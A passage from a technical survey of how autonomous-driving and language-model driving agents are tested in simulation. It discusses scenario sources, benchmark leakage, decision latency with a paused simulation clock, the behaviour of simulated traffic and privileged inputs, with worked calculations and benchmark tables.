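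| The vehicle hit a simulated driver who ignored traffic merging from the next lane | 4 |

Simulation faults caused 28 of the 51 failures. In another ten, the other road user did not react to the tested vehicle. The remaining 13 were real planner failures, but they happened in ordinary traffic. Without inspecting the scenes, a tester would have reported 51 failures in "hard" scenes, although most were due more to the simulator than to the planner.

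### Rebuilding crashes

A crash report describes a dangerous situation that actually occurred. To rebuild it, a tester takes the road layout from a map, the directions of travel from the police diagram, and the speeds from skid marks, damage or a vehicle's data recorder. Some guesswork remains. Suppose a car braked for 10 metres and hit a pedestrian at 30 km/h. Its original speed was 52 km/h if it braked at 7 m/s², but 47 km/h if the road was wet and it managed only 5 m/s².

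The tester also has to decide when the agent takes over. An agent that takes over five seconds before the impact and drives 2 m/s slower than the original driver will be 10 metres short of the crossing point when the pedestrian gets there, so it may pass the test without doing anything difficult. The pass could be due to cautious driving or lucky timing, and the tester can find out which by shifting the pedestrian's start by a second or two in each direction.

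Crash reports also select for situations in which people fail, but a language-model agent may fail in quite different ones. A truck that carries traffic cones safely through a junction produces no crash report, so a test set built from crash reports would leave out that scenario.

### Scripting by hand

Since mining had produced so little, Hallgarten and colleagues built their own benchmark, interPlan, by adding cones, crashed cars and stopped buses to nuPlan scenes recorded on real roads. They also changed some destinations so that the tested vehicle had to change lanes. The benchmark has 80 scenes, ten for each of eight types. Pedestrians step out when the tested vehicle approaches, at places such as bus stops where a driver could expect them. Some of the simulated drivers brake as soon as the vehicle starts to enter their lane, while more assertive ones wait until it has fully merged.

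PDM-Closed scored 42% on interPlan, the best result among the eight conventional planners tested. GameFormer, a learned planner, fell from 75% on ordinary scenes to 11% on interPlan. PDM-Closed cannot change lanes, and 30 of the 80 interPlan scenes require a lane change. Its low score therefore partly reflects a missing function that did not show up in ordinary nuPlan scenes, rather than poor judgement in a strange situation.

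Hallgarten and colleagues also built a hybrid in which a language model chooses the behaviour and a rule-based planner computes the path. They report that it did best on interPlan, but they designed both the hybrid and the test, so a good result on someone else's scenes would be more convincing.

The main limitation of scripting is that it covers only the rare events the scriptwriter thought of. A tester can roughly estimate how much is missing by collecting incidents that a real fleet encountered after the list of scripted events was finished. If 12 of 40 incidents fit none of the scripted types, the list misses roughly 30% of the incidents that fleet encounters.

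### Adversarial traffic

In an adversarial search, software changes the behaviour of other road users until the agent fails. It might start with a pedestrian stepping out 60 metres ahead, run the scene, measure how close the vehicle came to the pedestrian, and adjust the pedestrian's distance and speed to reduce that gap. Repeating this hundreds of times can uncover failures that would not have appeared in driving logs or hand-written scenarios.

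Left alone, the search will also find scenes that nobody could survive. A driver at speed $v$ who takes $t_r$ seconds to react and then brakes at $b$ needs a distance of

$$d = v\,t_r + \frac{v^2}{2b}$$

to stop. At 50 km/h, with a reaction time of 1.2 seconds and braking at 7 m/s², that is about 30 metres. A search that is free to place the pedestrian 5 metres ahead will do so, because this always produces a collision. The tester should therefore restrict the search to scenes in which a good driver could have done something.

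An adversarial search shows that a failure exists, but not how often it would happen on the road. It also tailors the scenes to one agent. If the tester finds 100 scenes in which agent A crashes and then runs agent B through them, B will probably look better even if the two are equally good overall. A fairer comparison would search against both agents and run each on both sets of scenes.

*Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) adds that most adversarial methods produce simplistic situations that depend too much on what other road users do. This limits how well they can test common sense. The cone truck, for example, is difficult because of how it looks, even though its driver does nothing wrong.

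### Road users played by a language model

A language model can write a scenario, for example by turning the sentence "a courier drops a parcel in the lane" into positions, speeds and triggers. It can also control the road users while the simulation runs. Gu, Yang and colleagues released the SemanticPlan benchmark in July 2026 in *Agent-driven Long-tail Simulation for Autonomous Driving*. People wrote its scenarios, and a language model controlled the road users.

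Annotators began with about 80 scenario types from their own driving experience. They removed those that the simulator could not stage, especially ones that depend on appearance, such as snow-covered roads, potholes and small debris. The cone truck would probably have been removed too. More than 50 types remained, including a pedestrian chasing a windblown hat, a cat asleep on the road, people drying crops on half the carriageway and residents square dancing. The list clearly reflects where the annotators drive. They then wrote a role for each participant, ran the scene and revised the roles until the participants behaved as intended. They placed each type in several real nuPlan scenes, which produced over 230 scenarios.

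Every two seconds, the Qwen3.6-27B vision-language model receives a participant's role, the outcome of its last action, a description and picture of its surroundings, and the history so far. For a pedestrian, it returns a direction, a speed of up to 4 m/s and sometimes an action, such as picking up an object or waving. A separate motion model turns this into a smooth path. For a driver, the language model names a manoeuvre and a conventional route planner carries it out. The simulated vehicles had a no-collision score of 0.905 with named manoeuvres, but only 0.285 when the language model drew their paths directly.

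The two-second interval between decisions limits how well anyone in the scene can react. A car at 50 km/h covers 28 metres in that time, and a pedestrian cannot jump back before their next decision.

The collision-prone track, one of two in SemanticPlan, tests whether a planner can make progress safely. Each run's score is the share of the route completed multiplied by a measure of staying on the drivable area, and it drops to zero if the planner causes a collision. PDM Hybrid came first of eight planners with 0.651, just ahead of PDM-Closed with 0.644. Diffusion Planner made the most progress (0.935, against 0.856 for PDM Hybrid), but its safety score was lower (0.425 against 0.774), and its overall score was 0.373.

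To save computing time, Gu and colleagues generated the pedestrians' movements on this track in advance, three times per scenario, and replayed them for every planner. Surrounding vehicles follow the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM). The language model gives the pedestrians more varied behaviour than ordinary logs would, but like recorded pedestrians, they do not react to the tested vehicle. None of the eight planners uses a language model, so the track's results are not evidence about language-model driving agents.

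The semantic track keeps the acting live. One evaluation took 15.1 hours, compared with 1.5 hours for the replayed track. Here the planner may have to obey a traffic officer, keep clear of medics treating an injured person, or honk at a crowd that will not move otherwise. Honking at the medics costs points. Gu and colleagues compared a planner that simply follows the IDM with two versions that consult Qwen3.6-27B every two seconds:

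| Planner | Progress, general scenes | Penalty, general scenes | Progress, honking scenes | Honking penalty | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDM alone | 0.580 | 0.574 | 0.499 | 0.000 | 0.353 |
| With language model | 0.600 | 0.561 | 0.562 | 0.024 | 0.389 |
| With language model, stop-prone | 0.395 | 0.146 | 0.335 | 0.004 | 0.309 |

The language model raised the overall score by 0.036, or about 10%. It also let the planner honk and change lanes, which the plain version does not do, so the comparison cannot show how much of the gain came from good judgement and how much from the extra actions. Gu and colleagues tested a version that always honks, which made more progress but also honked at the wrong people. A better control would be a simple rule, such as honking after five seconds at a standstill.

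The stop-prone version reduced the penalty in general scenes by about three quarters, but it also reduced progress by a third. Gu and colleagues had moved the goal in scenes where stopping was correct, so that waiting counted as success. The lost progress therefore presumably comes mostly from unnecessary stops.

Gu and colleagues also checked whether the actors followed their roles. For ten scenario types, software could verify this from the simulation log, for example by confirming that a courier had put down a parcel. The intended behaviour occurred in 88.9% of cases, compared with 65.3% and 70.8% for smaller Qwen models with 4 and 9 billion parameters. If the best figure also holds for the other scenario types, the labelled event is missing from about one scenario in nine, and a planner might get credit for handling an event that never happened, such as a child running into the road.

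### Scenes from video models

Generative world models can supply the appearance-dependent scenarios that SemanticPlan's annotators had to discard. In February 2026, Waymo (2026) announced the Waymo World Model, built on Genie 3, a general world model from Google DeepMind. Waymo's examples include a tornado, an elephant, a pedestrian dressed as a T-rex, and a vehicle with furniture balanced precariously on top. The model generates camera images and lidar data, which consist of distances measured with laser pulses.

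Engineers can control a scene in three ways. They can change how the tested vehicle drives, for example to see what would have happened if it had not yielded. They can rearrange the road, the traffic signals and the other road users. They can also describe the weather, the time of day or an entire scene in words. Waymo argues that starting from Genie 3 helps because a simulator trained only on a company's own driving data learns from a limited range of situations, whereas a model pretrained on a huge variety of videos can depict situations the fleet has never encountered.

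But a prompt doesn't specify every detail. If the furniture slides off the roof, the video model determines when it falls, how far it bounces and whether it breaks up. Whether the vehicle behind was following too closely depends on those details, and there are fewer recordings to check them against when the event is rarer.

The Decoder, in *Waymo taps Google Deepmind's Genie 3 to simulate driving scenarios*, noted that Waymo's announcement contained no benchmark results or independent evaluations. The announcement shows that Waymo can generate striking scenes, but it gives no basis for estimating how many are realistic or how well Waymo's vehicles handle them.

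World models can also start from ordinary videos. Waymo says its model can convert dashcam footage into a simulation of what Waymo's sensors would have recorded, and that this gives the highest degree of "realism and factuality". *OpenLongTail* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents an open-source system for a similar task. It estimates the camera's movement from a front-facing video, then generates the missing side and rear views. The system is mainly meant to turn dashcam clips of rare events into training data for agents that need several cameras, so it isn't a test set.

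In a scene generated from dashcam footage, the front view is real, but much of the rest is a guess. Suppose a dashcam records a mattress falling from a car ahead. The choice between swerving left and braking depends on whether the left lane was free, and the dashcam may never have filmed that lane. The generator will fill it with something plausible, which can change which action is right. Testers should therefore decide what is in the left lane themselves and run the scene both with and without a car there.

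### Checking a scenario before using it

Whatever the source, a tester can check each scenario for physical feasibility, avoidability, plausibility to people and agreement with recorded behaviour.

Checking whether a scenario is physically possible is mostly arithmetic. Suppose a car cuts in by moving 3.5 metres sideways in one second. If it accelerates sideways for the first half of the movement and slows for the second, it needs a lateral acceleration of $4 \times 3.5 / 1^2 = 14$ m/s². Tyres on dry asphalt provide about 8 m/s², so no real car could do this. Over 1.4 seconds, the same movement needs about 7 m/s², which is just about possible.

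A scene is avoidable if the tested vehicle could have prevented the collision. The simplest check compares the stopping distance above with the distance to the hazard, so a scene where a pedestrian appears 20 metres in front of a car doing 50 km/h fails. But a careful driver might have slowed to 30 km/h on seeing a stopped bus, and could then have stopped in 15 metres. The check should therefore account for any warning signs in the scene. Excluding every scene that fails the simple check would remove the ones that test anticipation.

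Gerstenecker and colleagues ran a rule-based expert through each scenario to check whether the hazard could be avoided. The expert succeeded on 95.3% of their unusual routes, so nearly all of them can be completed. However, they extended the expert's rules to cover the new scenarios, and it knows the exact position of every object, so its success doesn't show whether a driver relying on a camera would have seen the obstacle in time.

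Human raters can catch behaviour that is physically possible but odd, such as a pedestrian who stops in the middle of the road and turns around four times. They should see generated and recorded scenes mixed, without knowing which is which. The recorded scenes should include rare ones, because real rare events can also look implausible. If raters reject 20% of real rare scenes, a rejection rate of 25% for generated ones is quite good. SemanticPlan's annotators inspected their own scenes, which helps catch mistakes but is a weaker check than blind rating by other people.

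Comparing simulated scenarios with driving logs can reveal problems that raters miss. In SemanticPlan, the pedestrians' average acceleration was 2.90 m/s², close to the 2.96 m/s² in nuPlan logs, partly because Gu and colleagues trained the motion model on nuPlan pedestrians. But the language model sets the speed, and the simulated pedestrians averaged 2.04 m/s, compared with 0.97 m/s in the logs.

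That difference can determine whether a crash is avoidable. Suppose a pedestrian starts 3 metres from the path of a car doing 50 km/h, and the two would meet if neither changed speed. A pedestrian moving at 0.97 m/s takes 3.1 seconds to reach the car's path, so the car is 43 metres away when they set off and the driver has room to stop. At 2.04 m/s, they take 1.5 seconds, so the car is only 20 metres away when they set off and will hit them at about 43 km/h even if the driver reacts normally.

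Some of the extra speed is realistic, because SemanticPlan includes marathon runners and people dashing for a bus. A fair test would compare its hurrying pedestrians with recorded people who were also in a hurry. No one has made that comparison yet, so part of the planners' low safety scores may come from pedestrians who move unrealistically fast.

### One model in several roles

On SemanticPlan's semantic track, Qwen3.6-27B both plays the road users and advises the planner. Its output for each pedestrian includes a short description of what they are visibly doing, such as "waving to stop a car", which the simulator passes to the planner. The adviser therefore reads a description written by another copy of the same model. A real vehicle would have to recognise the gesture from a camera image. A captioning model did the equivalent step for GPT-3.5 by recognising the cones as cargo.

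Sharing a model could help the planner, because the descriptions use words and ideas that the model readily understands. But two copies that both tend to yield may each wait for the other to go first. And if a language model also writes the scenarios, it may leave out situations that it would fail to understand as a driver.

SemanticPlan calculates its scores with fixed formulas. If a language model also judged the driving, its biases would affect the scores, as happened when NVIDIA used the same critic to reward and grade reasoning traces.

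To measure the effect, a tester can use two model families and run every combination of driver and traffic. Here are some invented scores:

| | Traffic played by model Q | Traffic played by model M |
|---|---|---|
| Driver advised by Q | 0.39 | 0.34 |
| Driver advised by M | 0.36 | 0.37 |

The average advantage of sharing a model is half the difference between the two matched pairs and the two mixed ones:

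$$\frac{(0.39+0.37)-(0.34+0.36)}{2} = 0.03$$

An advantage of that size would account for most of the 0.036 that the language model added in SemanticPlan. Gu and colleagues varied the model that plays the road users, but only within the Qwen family and only to test whether it followed the script. So we don't know how much of the planner's gain would remain if a different model played the road users.

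### Training on the test scenarios

A scenario that is rare on the road can still be familiar to the agent from training. In *RoboTron-Sim*, Xiao, Feng and colleagues (2025) generated 13 categories of dangerous events in CARLA to train a driving model. This is a sensible use of a simulator, but testing the model on the same 13 categories would measure how well it had learned them and couldn't show that it can handle unfamiliar events.

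This kind of leakage can happen even when the test routes are new. CARLA's standard parked-car scenario always places the car in the same position relative to the lane, so an agent trained on it in one town can recognise it in another. According to Gerstenecker and colleagues, the prominent CARLA benchmarks usually test agents on the same scenarios they trained on, so success may come from memory.

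Their Fail2Drive benchmark has 100 pairs of routes. Both routes in a pair use the same location and traffic, but one contains a standard CARLA situation, or no special event, and the other contains something new. An animal may replace a pedestrian, for instance, or a construction site may lose its warning sign. There are 17 new scenario classes in all. Gerstenecker and colleagues ran each of seven learned driving models three times with different random seeds:

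| Driving model | Uses a language model | Success, familiar routes | Success, altered routes | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimLingo | Yes | 79.3% | 55.0% | 30.6% |
| Orion | Yes | 52.0% | 46.0% | 11.5% |
| TransFuser++ | No | 78.5% | 61.1% | 22.2% |
| HiP-AD | No | 70.7% | 56.7% | 19.8% |
| PlanT 2.0 | No | 85.0% | 58.0% | 31.8% |
| UniAD | No | 36.3% | 27.6% | 24.0% |
| TCP | No | 39.1% | 31.4% | 19.7% |

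The average drop was 22.8%. The two language-model agents lost 21% on average and the other five lost 23.5%, which is too small a difference to mean much with so few models. Orion's small drop looks less impressive because it failed almost half of the familiar routes.

PlanT 2.0 went from a perfect score to zero when construction sites had the large warning sign but no cones, even though it receives the exact position of every object. It had apparently learned to change lanes for cones rather than for blocked lanes in general. SimLingo collided in 87% of the scenes in which pedestrians walked along the road ahead, and its text often described a car or cyclist that wasn't there. Its base model was presumably trained on many pictures of people walking on roads, but this did not help SimLingo when driving.

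The pairs don't always isolate unfamiliarity. Replacing a pedestrian with an animal does, because the required action stays the same. Across the four models that did best on familiar routes, the average score fell by only 7.2% in the group of scenes that required slowing or stopping for something that looked different. The largest fall, 53.6%, was in scenes that required new behaviour, such as waiting at a completely blocked road. These scenes were usually paired with an empty version of the same road, so the drop combines the difficulty of handling any obstacle with the difficulty of handling an unfamiliar one.

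A tester can separate failures caused by unfamiliarity from other failures by training the same agent twice, once with blocked roads in the training data and once without. If the two versions pass 80% and 50% of new blocked-road scenes, familiarity raises the pass rate by 30 percentage points, and the failures in the remaining 20% of scenes have some other cause.

Leakage is harder to rule out when the training data come from real drives. Liu and colleagues used OpenLongTail to fine-tune Alpamayo-R1 and then tested it in AlpaSim on 53 long-tail events. These are the average results for four groups of events:

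| Fine-tuning data | AlpaSim score | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.534 | 58.8% |
| 10,000 random clips | 0.716 | 11.1% |
| Random clips and long-tail clips with generated views | 0.748 | 0.0% |
| Random clips and long-tail clips with real views | 0.764 | 0.0% |

The random clips alone produced 85% of the agent's score improvement with generated long-tail data. The percentages for the separate groups are also consistent with a total of only 18 cases, including two with cyclists and two with work zones. If so, the drop from 11.1% to zero means two fewer collisions.

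Liu and colleagues kept whole scenes out of the training data when they tested their video generator on unfamiliar places, but they describe no similar separation between the clips that trained the driving agent and the 53 events that tested it. Adding clips from Waymo's dataset made the agent worse at complex intersections, which they attribute to differences between Waymo's data and NVIDIA's. NVIDIA's long-tail data contain 62 examples of people directing traffic at such intersections, while the Waymo data contain none. The agent seems to do best on rare events when it has trained on similar ones, so resemblance would probably matter even if the training clips and test events were strictly separated. This is useful to a developer, but it only weakly supports the idea that general knowledge fills gaps in the training data.

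Familiar routes may also be a poor test of the benefits of language. In *BLUE*, Ling, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran SimLingo repeatedly on Bench2Drive, with and without the text it normally generates before acting. Of the 220 routes, the text clearly helped on about 32 (14.5%), clearly hurt on about 52 (23.6%) and made no clear difference on the other 136 or so.

Ling and colleagues conclude that when language helps depends on the model rather than on the driving scenario. They trained a small network to decide when SimLingo should generate text, and it worked less well when they trained it on another driving model's results. SimLingo succeeded on 76.2% of routes with the network trained on its own results and on 71.6% with the other. The 32 routes therefore cannot simply be treated as a test of reasoning. A tester needs to run each agent with and without its text on both familiar and altered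 routes, and see whether the text makes the drop in performance any smaller.

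## Time, traffic and information while the agent drives in simulation

After choosing a scenario, a tester must decide whether the simulated clock runs while the model computes, how other road users move, and what information about the scene the agent receives. Each choice can make the task easier or harder than real driving, sometimes by more than the performance gap between two competing agents. Papers often mention these choices only briefly, in the experimental set-up or an appendix.

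### When the simulator waits for the model

A simulator advances in short steps called ticks, often 50 milliseconds long. In synchronous mode, it waits for the agent's command before computing the next tick, so no simulated time passes even if the model takes two seconds to answer. In asynchronous mode, the simulated traffic keeps moving while the model computes its answer. Testers have a good reason to prefer synchronous mode, because asynchronous results depend on how busy the computer is.

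SteerVLA, published in February 2026, has two levels, a VLM that writes instructions and a VLA that follows them. Gao and colleagues trained both on the SimLingo dataset, which contains driving in CARLA with a short description of each action. They had Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite rewrite the descriptions to include how sharply the car turned or braked. On Bench2Drive's 220 scenarios, SteerVLA's driving score was 4.77 points above SimLingo's. The two-level design accounted for 2.87 of those points, and the richer descriptions and reasoning traces for the other 1.90.

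Gao and colleagues also picked out 11 scenario types that they considered long-tail, with 80 routes in total. SteerVLA's lead on this subset was 8.04 points, but it was very uneven:

| Scenario type | Routes | SimLingo | SteerVLA | Contribution to the 8.04 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Construction zone | 10 | 62.66 | 96.50 | +4.23 |
| Traffic accident | 10 | 68.91 | 86.33 | +2.18 |
| Blocked intersection | 5 | 76.86 | 100.00 | +1.45 |
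| Crossing vehicle runs a red light | 5 | 71.94 | 72.06 | +0.01 |
| Sudden hard braking | 5 | 100.00 | 98.86 | −0.07 |
| Jaywalking pedestrian | 10 | 100.00 | 95.00 | −0.63 |
| Five other types | 35 | 90.00 | 92.00 | +0.88 |

Nearly all of the gain comes from the first three types. In each, something blocks the way, and the car can usually stop while the agent decides what to do. SteerVLA gained almost nothing, or lost a little, in the three types that require a quick reaction, although a difference of 5 points over ten routes could come from a single bad run.

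SteerVLA made a new decision every 0.05 simulated seconds, but each decision took 2.51 seconds to compute on one NVIDIA L40, a data-centre graphics processor. Because the lower model waits for the upper one at every step, these figures suggest that the simulation clock stopped during each computation, for about 50 times as long as the interval being simulated.

At 50 km/h, a car covers about 35 metres in 2.51 seconds. If a pedestrian steps out just as the camera takes an image, the car travels those 35 metres before the new command arrives and another 14 while braking at 7 m/s². It needs 49 metres to stop, compared with about 30 for a driver who reacts in 1.2 seconds. If the pedestrian steps out just after the image, the agent first finishes a decision based on an empty road, which almost doubles the delay. SteerVLA scored its 95 points for jaywalking pedestrians with a simulated car that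 reacted about 50 times faster than the tested system could have on that processor.

Gao and colleagues report the 2.51 seconds and say they did not optimise speed because they ran the closed-loop tests entirely in simulation. They leave the usual acceleration techniques to future work. This is a reasonable way to study whether a model chooses the right manoeuvre, but the result supports only the claim that SteerVLA would drive this well if it could decide within one tick. Halting the clock also favours designs that add computation. A second model that writes instructions takes no simulated time, so a comparison with a single-model agent includes the benefit of the extra reasoning but not the delay.

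### How far acceleration helps

Engineers can make models faster. In *FlashDrive*, Li, Liang and colleagues (2026) cut the time Alpamayo 1.5 needed per decision on a workstation graphics card from 717 to 151 milliseconds, using several changes together. Three quarters of the images in each input had already appeared in the previous one, so they reused the earlier computation for those images. A small draft model proposed several words of the reasoning trace at once for the large model to check. They also skipped half of the steps that refine the path, stored most of the model's numbers at lower precision, and used more efficient software.

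| Agent and computer | Time per decision | Distance covered at 50 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| SteerVLA, L40 | 2.51 s | 34.9 m |
| Alpamayo 1.5, workstation card | 0.717 s | 10.0 m |
| The same with FlashDrive | 0.151 s | 2.1 m |
| Alpamayo 1.5, Jetson Thor | 3.77 s | 52.4 m |
| The same with FlashDrive | 0.944 s | 13.1 m |

Even the accelerated model took almost a second on Jetson Thor, an embedded computer closer to what a production vehicle might carry. NVIDIA reported a latency of 99 milliseconds for Alpamayo-R1 in its test vehicle. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the table, because latency depends on the size of the model, the computer and the software. But the figure is for the version that ran in the vehicle, so it can't be applied to a larger version that produced the best simulated scores.

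In AlpaSim, FlashDrive cut the time for a full simulation step from 1,150 to 463 milliseconds. That time includes rendering the images and optimising the path, so it is not the agent's reaction time. Li and colleagues present the speedup as a way to run more tests on the same computers. Across 100 recorded clips, the collision rate fell from 0.19 to 0.15 and the rate of leaving the road from 0.41 to 0.32, while driving in the wrong lane rose from 0.45 to 0.51. If the tests used NVIDIA's usual ten plans per simulated second, the simulation clock must have paused for both versions, since even the faster version's 151 milliseconds is longer than the 100 milliseconds between plans. The differences would then come from changes in the paths or from chance, and the results would not reflect any benefit from reacting sooner.

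An accelerated model is also a slightly different agent, so it needs its own test on rare scenes. The draft model works well because reasoning traces in driving are short and follow a template. In a strange scene, the large model may reject more of the draft model's proposals and take longer to finish. If so, the average latency over ordinary clips would understate the latency in rare scenes. A tester can check this by recording latency separately for each scenario.

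Another approach runs a slow model and a fast one side by side. *AutoMoT* (2026) reuses the stored output of its scene-understanding part, which cuts the time per step from 117.3 to 37.0 milliseconds, and reports that planning hardly changes. The fast part can respond to a new obstacle straight away, but anything that depends on the slow part still arrives late. With the cone truck, the fast part might detect cones within 40 milliseconds and brake before the slow part has identified them as cargo. A report on such an agent should give the response times of both parts.

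### Including the delay in the test

Testers don't have to give up the repeatability of a synchronous simulator to include the delay. *Software-Hardware Co-optimization for Modular E2E AV Paradigm* (2026) describes a simple method. If computing a decision takes longer than a tick, the agent skips the decisions it would have missed, and the simulator keeps applying the previous steering, throttle and brake values. With a latency $\tau$ and a tick of length $\Delta t$, a command based on the image from tick $k$ takes effect at tick

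$$k + \left\lceil \frac{\tau}{\Delta t} \right\rceil$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. With 50-millisecond ticks, Alpamayo 1.5 would act 15 ticks late on the workstation card, or 4 ticks late with FlashDrive. SteerVLA would act 51 ticks late.

The tester should measure $\tau$ on the computer intended for the vehicle and draw from the whole range of measured values, including the slow ones. The result also depends on what the car does during the wait. Holding the steering wheel still for 0.7 seconds in a bend takes the car out of its lane, but if the agent outputs a path several seconds long, the car can keep following the last one. Letting it do so is fairer to the agent and closer to how such a vehicle would work. However, the old path can't account for a pedestrian who was not yet visible when the agent planned it.

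*SWIFT* (2026) shows how much a delay can cost. It tests a world-action model, so its results do not directly measure a language-model agent. Bench2Drive's standard procedure waits for each decision. The *SWIFT* experiment added fixed delays, during which the simulated traffic moved on and the car followed its earlier commands:

| Added delay | Driving score | Routes completed successfully |
|---|---|---|
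| None (standard procedure) | 80.30 | 56.36% |
| 100 ms | 75.62 | 52.12% |
| 500 ms | 50.24 | 16.67% |
| 1,000 ms | 11.32 | 0.91% |

A delay of a tenth of a second lowered the score by 4.68 points, about as much as SteerVLA's lead over SimLingo. With a delay of one second, the agent succeeded on about two of the 220 routes. Another agent might lose less, especially if its training included delayed commands. Even so, a score from a simulation that pauses while the agent decides is weak evidence of how well an agent that needs a second or more to decide would drive in real time.

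Li, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Think at 5 Hz, Act at 20 Hz*, studied a smaller delay in LMDrive, a language-model agent for CARLA. They note that public agents of this kind either slow the simulator down or repeat old commands between decisions. LMDrive computes a command on every second tick and repeats it on the next. Li and colleagues added a small, fast network that computes commands from the language model's stored output, and tested it at 10 and 20 new commands per second. At the higher rate, the agent completed 94.0% of the route, up from 82.1%, and committed a third fewer red-light violations.

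Yet the driving score did not improve (34.0 at the lower rate, 32.9 at the higher), because the car that got further also collected more penalties. The driving score alone therefore hides the effect of fresher commands. The agent's full step took 58 milliseconds, but the simulator's tick was 50. The simulator waited the remaining 8 milliseconds, so even this study of latency gave the agent a little time to compute while the simulation was paused.

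On a real road, time keeps passing while a model chooses its next command. In *DrivingBench* (2026), general-purpose models drove a Toyota Corolla by sending it motion commands, and the car kept moving while a command was active. The median time before a new motion command was 4.9 seconds for Astra, 5.4 for Sol, 12.5 for Grok and 22.2 for Fable. With Astra, the car had typically travelled about 4 metres since the camera took the model's latest image. That distance is manageable at very low speed, but at 50 km/h a car covers 68 metres in 4.9 seconds.

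The slowest model, Fable, drove in a stop-and-go pattern, and the Corolla's steering motor turns the wheels only once the car is rolling. A steering change took a median of 4.0 seconds from rest and 1.9 seconds on the move, so stopping to compute the next move made the car worse at corners. Simply adding a delay to an idealised simulated car would not reproduce this effect.

### Traffic that cannot react

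Log replay has a similar problem with timing, because the recorded road users move when they did in the recording, even if the agent is slower than the human driver was. Suppose a car waits at a red light with another car 3 metres behind it. In the recording, the human sets off when the light turns green, and the driver behind follows a second later, accelerating at 1.5 m/s². If the agent sets off three seconds later than the human did, the replayed car reaches its bumper just as it starts to move. A real driver would have waited and perhaps honked.

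Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) report this effect in *Lao Siji*. They adapted openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system without a language model, and came third in NVIDIA's 2026 AlpaSim challenge, in which other road users repeat their logged movements. Making the car stop exactly where the human driver had, and for as long, produced no measurable improvement. One reason they give is that if the car stops on time but sets off late, the replayed vehicle behind hits it. The scoring also ignored traffic lights, so waiting at them correctly did not raise the car's score.

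Arriving early also causes trouble. In 31 of the 35 front collisions with known human timing, the adapted system was ahead of the human driver, by a median of 2.0 seconds. A car that enters a junction two seconds early may meet crossing traffic that the human didn't face. In real life, the crossing driver might or might not have had time to brake. A collision count can't distinguish these cases, so somebody has to watch the recordings.

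Log replay can also make an agent look better than it is. If a driver in the recording slowed down to let the human driver merge, the replayed car will leave the same gap for the agent, even if the agent never signalled or moved towards the lane. Replayed cars don't react to an agent that hesitates either, so in the extreme case it can avoid collisions by hardly driving. On HUGSIM, another neural reconstruction simulator, the original openpilot had the best no-collision score of the seven systems compared (0.819) but completed only about 22% of the route. Gao and colleagues left it out of their ranking because its frequent stalling inflated the collision scores.

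Reactive traffic removes some of these faults and adds others. The Intelligent Driver Model responds to the present gap without any reaction time. Imagine that the agent pulls out at 8 m/s, leaving a gap of 8 metres to a car approaching at 14 m/s. To avoid a collision by braking from the first instant, the driver needs a deceleration of

$$\frac{(14-8)^2}{2\times 8} = 2.25\ \text{m/s}^2$$

which is gentle. A person who needs 1.2 seconds to react has used up 7.2 of the 8 metres before braking, and would then need 22.5 m/s², far more than tyres can provide. The same manoeuvre passes in rule-based traffic and causes a crash on the road. An agent that pushes into small gaps will therefore do well among simulated drivers who always make room.

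A learned traffic model predicts each road user's next movement based on recorded driving. It can reproduce slow reactions, impatience and hesitation without anyone writing rules for them. But recordings contain few examples of how drivers behave around a fallen mattress or a vehicle stopped for no visible reason, so the model has to extrapolate in the scenes being tested. The model can also cause crashes itself, as happened in SemanticPlan when a language model drew the vehicles' paths directly.

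Log replay is adequate for an agent that stays close to the recorded human driver's path and timing, for example when it drives past the cone truck at a steady speed. Scenes that depend on negotiation, such as merging around roadworks, need traffic that responds to the agent. A tester can run the same scenes with replayed, rule-based and learned traffic and inspect those whose result changes. If an agent passes 70 of 100 scenes with log replay and 85 with rule-based traffic, the net difference of 15 comes from the other drivers' behaviour. Adding a reaction time to the rule-based drivers would show how many of the extra passes depend on those drivers reacting instantly.

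### What the agent is told

A simulator records every object's exact position and speed. Researchers call such information privileged if a real vehicle would have to estimate it from its sensors or could not obtain it at all. Text-only agents depend heavily on this information. For example, DiLu relied on written traffic descriptions, and GPT-3.5 on safety-checking tools.

Cameras are much less exact. Suppose a camera-based detector measures the distance to a stopped car with an error of up to 1 metre either way. Two measurements half a second apart can then differ by 2 metres, so the car can seem to be moving at 4 m/s, or about 14 km/h. An agent that plans well when given the true speed may follow this car as if it were slow traffic. Detectors also miss objects entirely, and presumably do so more often when the object is unusual.

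Privileged information can be useful when a test measures only how an agent makes decisions. For example, because PlanT 2.0 receives exact positions, perception errors could not have caused its failures at construction sites without cones. But even an accurate list of objects can omit something that any camera image would show, such as the truck bed under the cones.

A simulator's map can reveal the correct path through a rare scene. At new roadworks, the map in a real vehicle will often show the old lanes, while a simulator may supply the altered ones. Route information can also reveal the path. On Odyssey, a benchmark of long drives, the TransFuser model that the AlpaSim challenge organisers trained scored 55.2, compared with 49.4 for Lao Siji. Gao and colleagues point out that TransFuser received target points from the recorded route. Closely spaced points can reveal which side of an obstacle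 the human driver passed on.

Text inputs need the same scrutiny. LMDrive can receive short notices while driving, and in one example from Li and colleagues' fast-slow study, the car brakes for a red light after receiving a notice about it. This tests whether the agent follows a warning, which is much easier than finding the light in the image.

The information an agent receives while driving can also differ from what its developers used in training. To write SteerVLA's reasoning traces, Gao and colleagues took the positions and speeds of other road users from the dataset's three-dimensional labels. SteerVLA had no access to these labels during the test, so using them in training was legitimate. However, applying the same method to real recordings requires labels of similar quality.

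SteerVLA had less information than most real vehicles because it used a single front camera. Gao and colleagues blame this for some of its failures, such as not yielding to an emergency vehicle approaching from behind. It scored 76 points in that scenario type, and SimLingo, which also has one camera, scored 70. More cameras might raise both scores, so the single camera may make SteerVLA look worse, even though the halted clock makes it look better.

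To measure the effect of privileged information, a tester can give the same agent a perfect object list, then a list with realistic errors, and finally the output of a real detector. If the agent passes 80%, 65% and 55% of the scenes, perfect perception raised its pass rate by 25 percentage points over the real detector. The errors in the second list should depend on the scene, since a detector that is reliable on ordinary cars may fail on a person in a dinosaur costume.

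Rules applied between the model and the controls can matter just as much. The Lao Siji system limits its speed with a rule based on an estimate of the vehicle ahead. Without that rule, at-fault front collisions rose from 15 to 76 in 433 scenes. The driving model was the same in both cases, so readers of a paper that didn't mention the rule would credit the model with braking that came from the rule.

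### Run conditions to report

A report on a simulated test should state:

- the simulated time between decisions, the measured time to compute one, the computer used, and whether the clock ran meanwhile;
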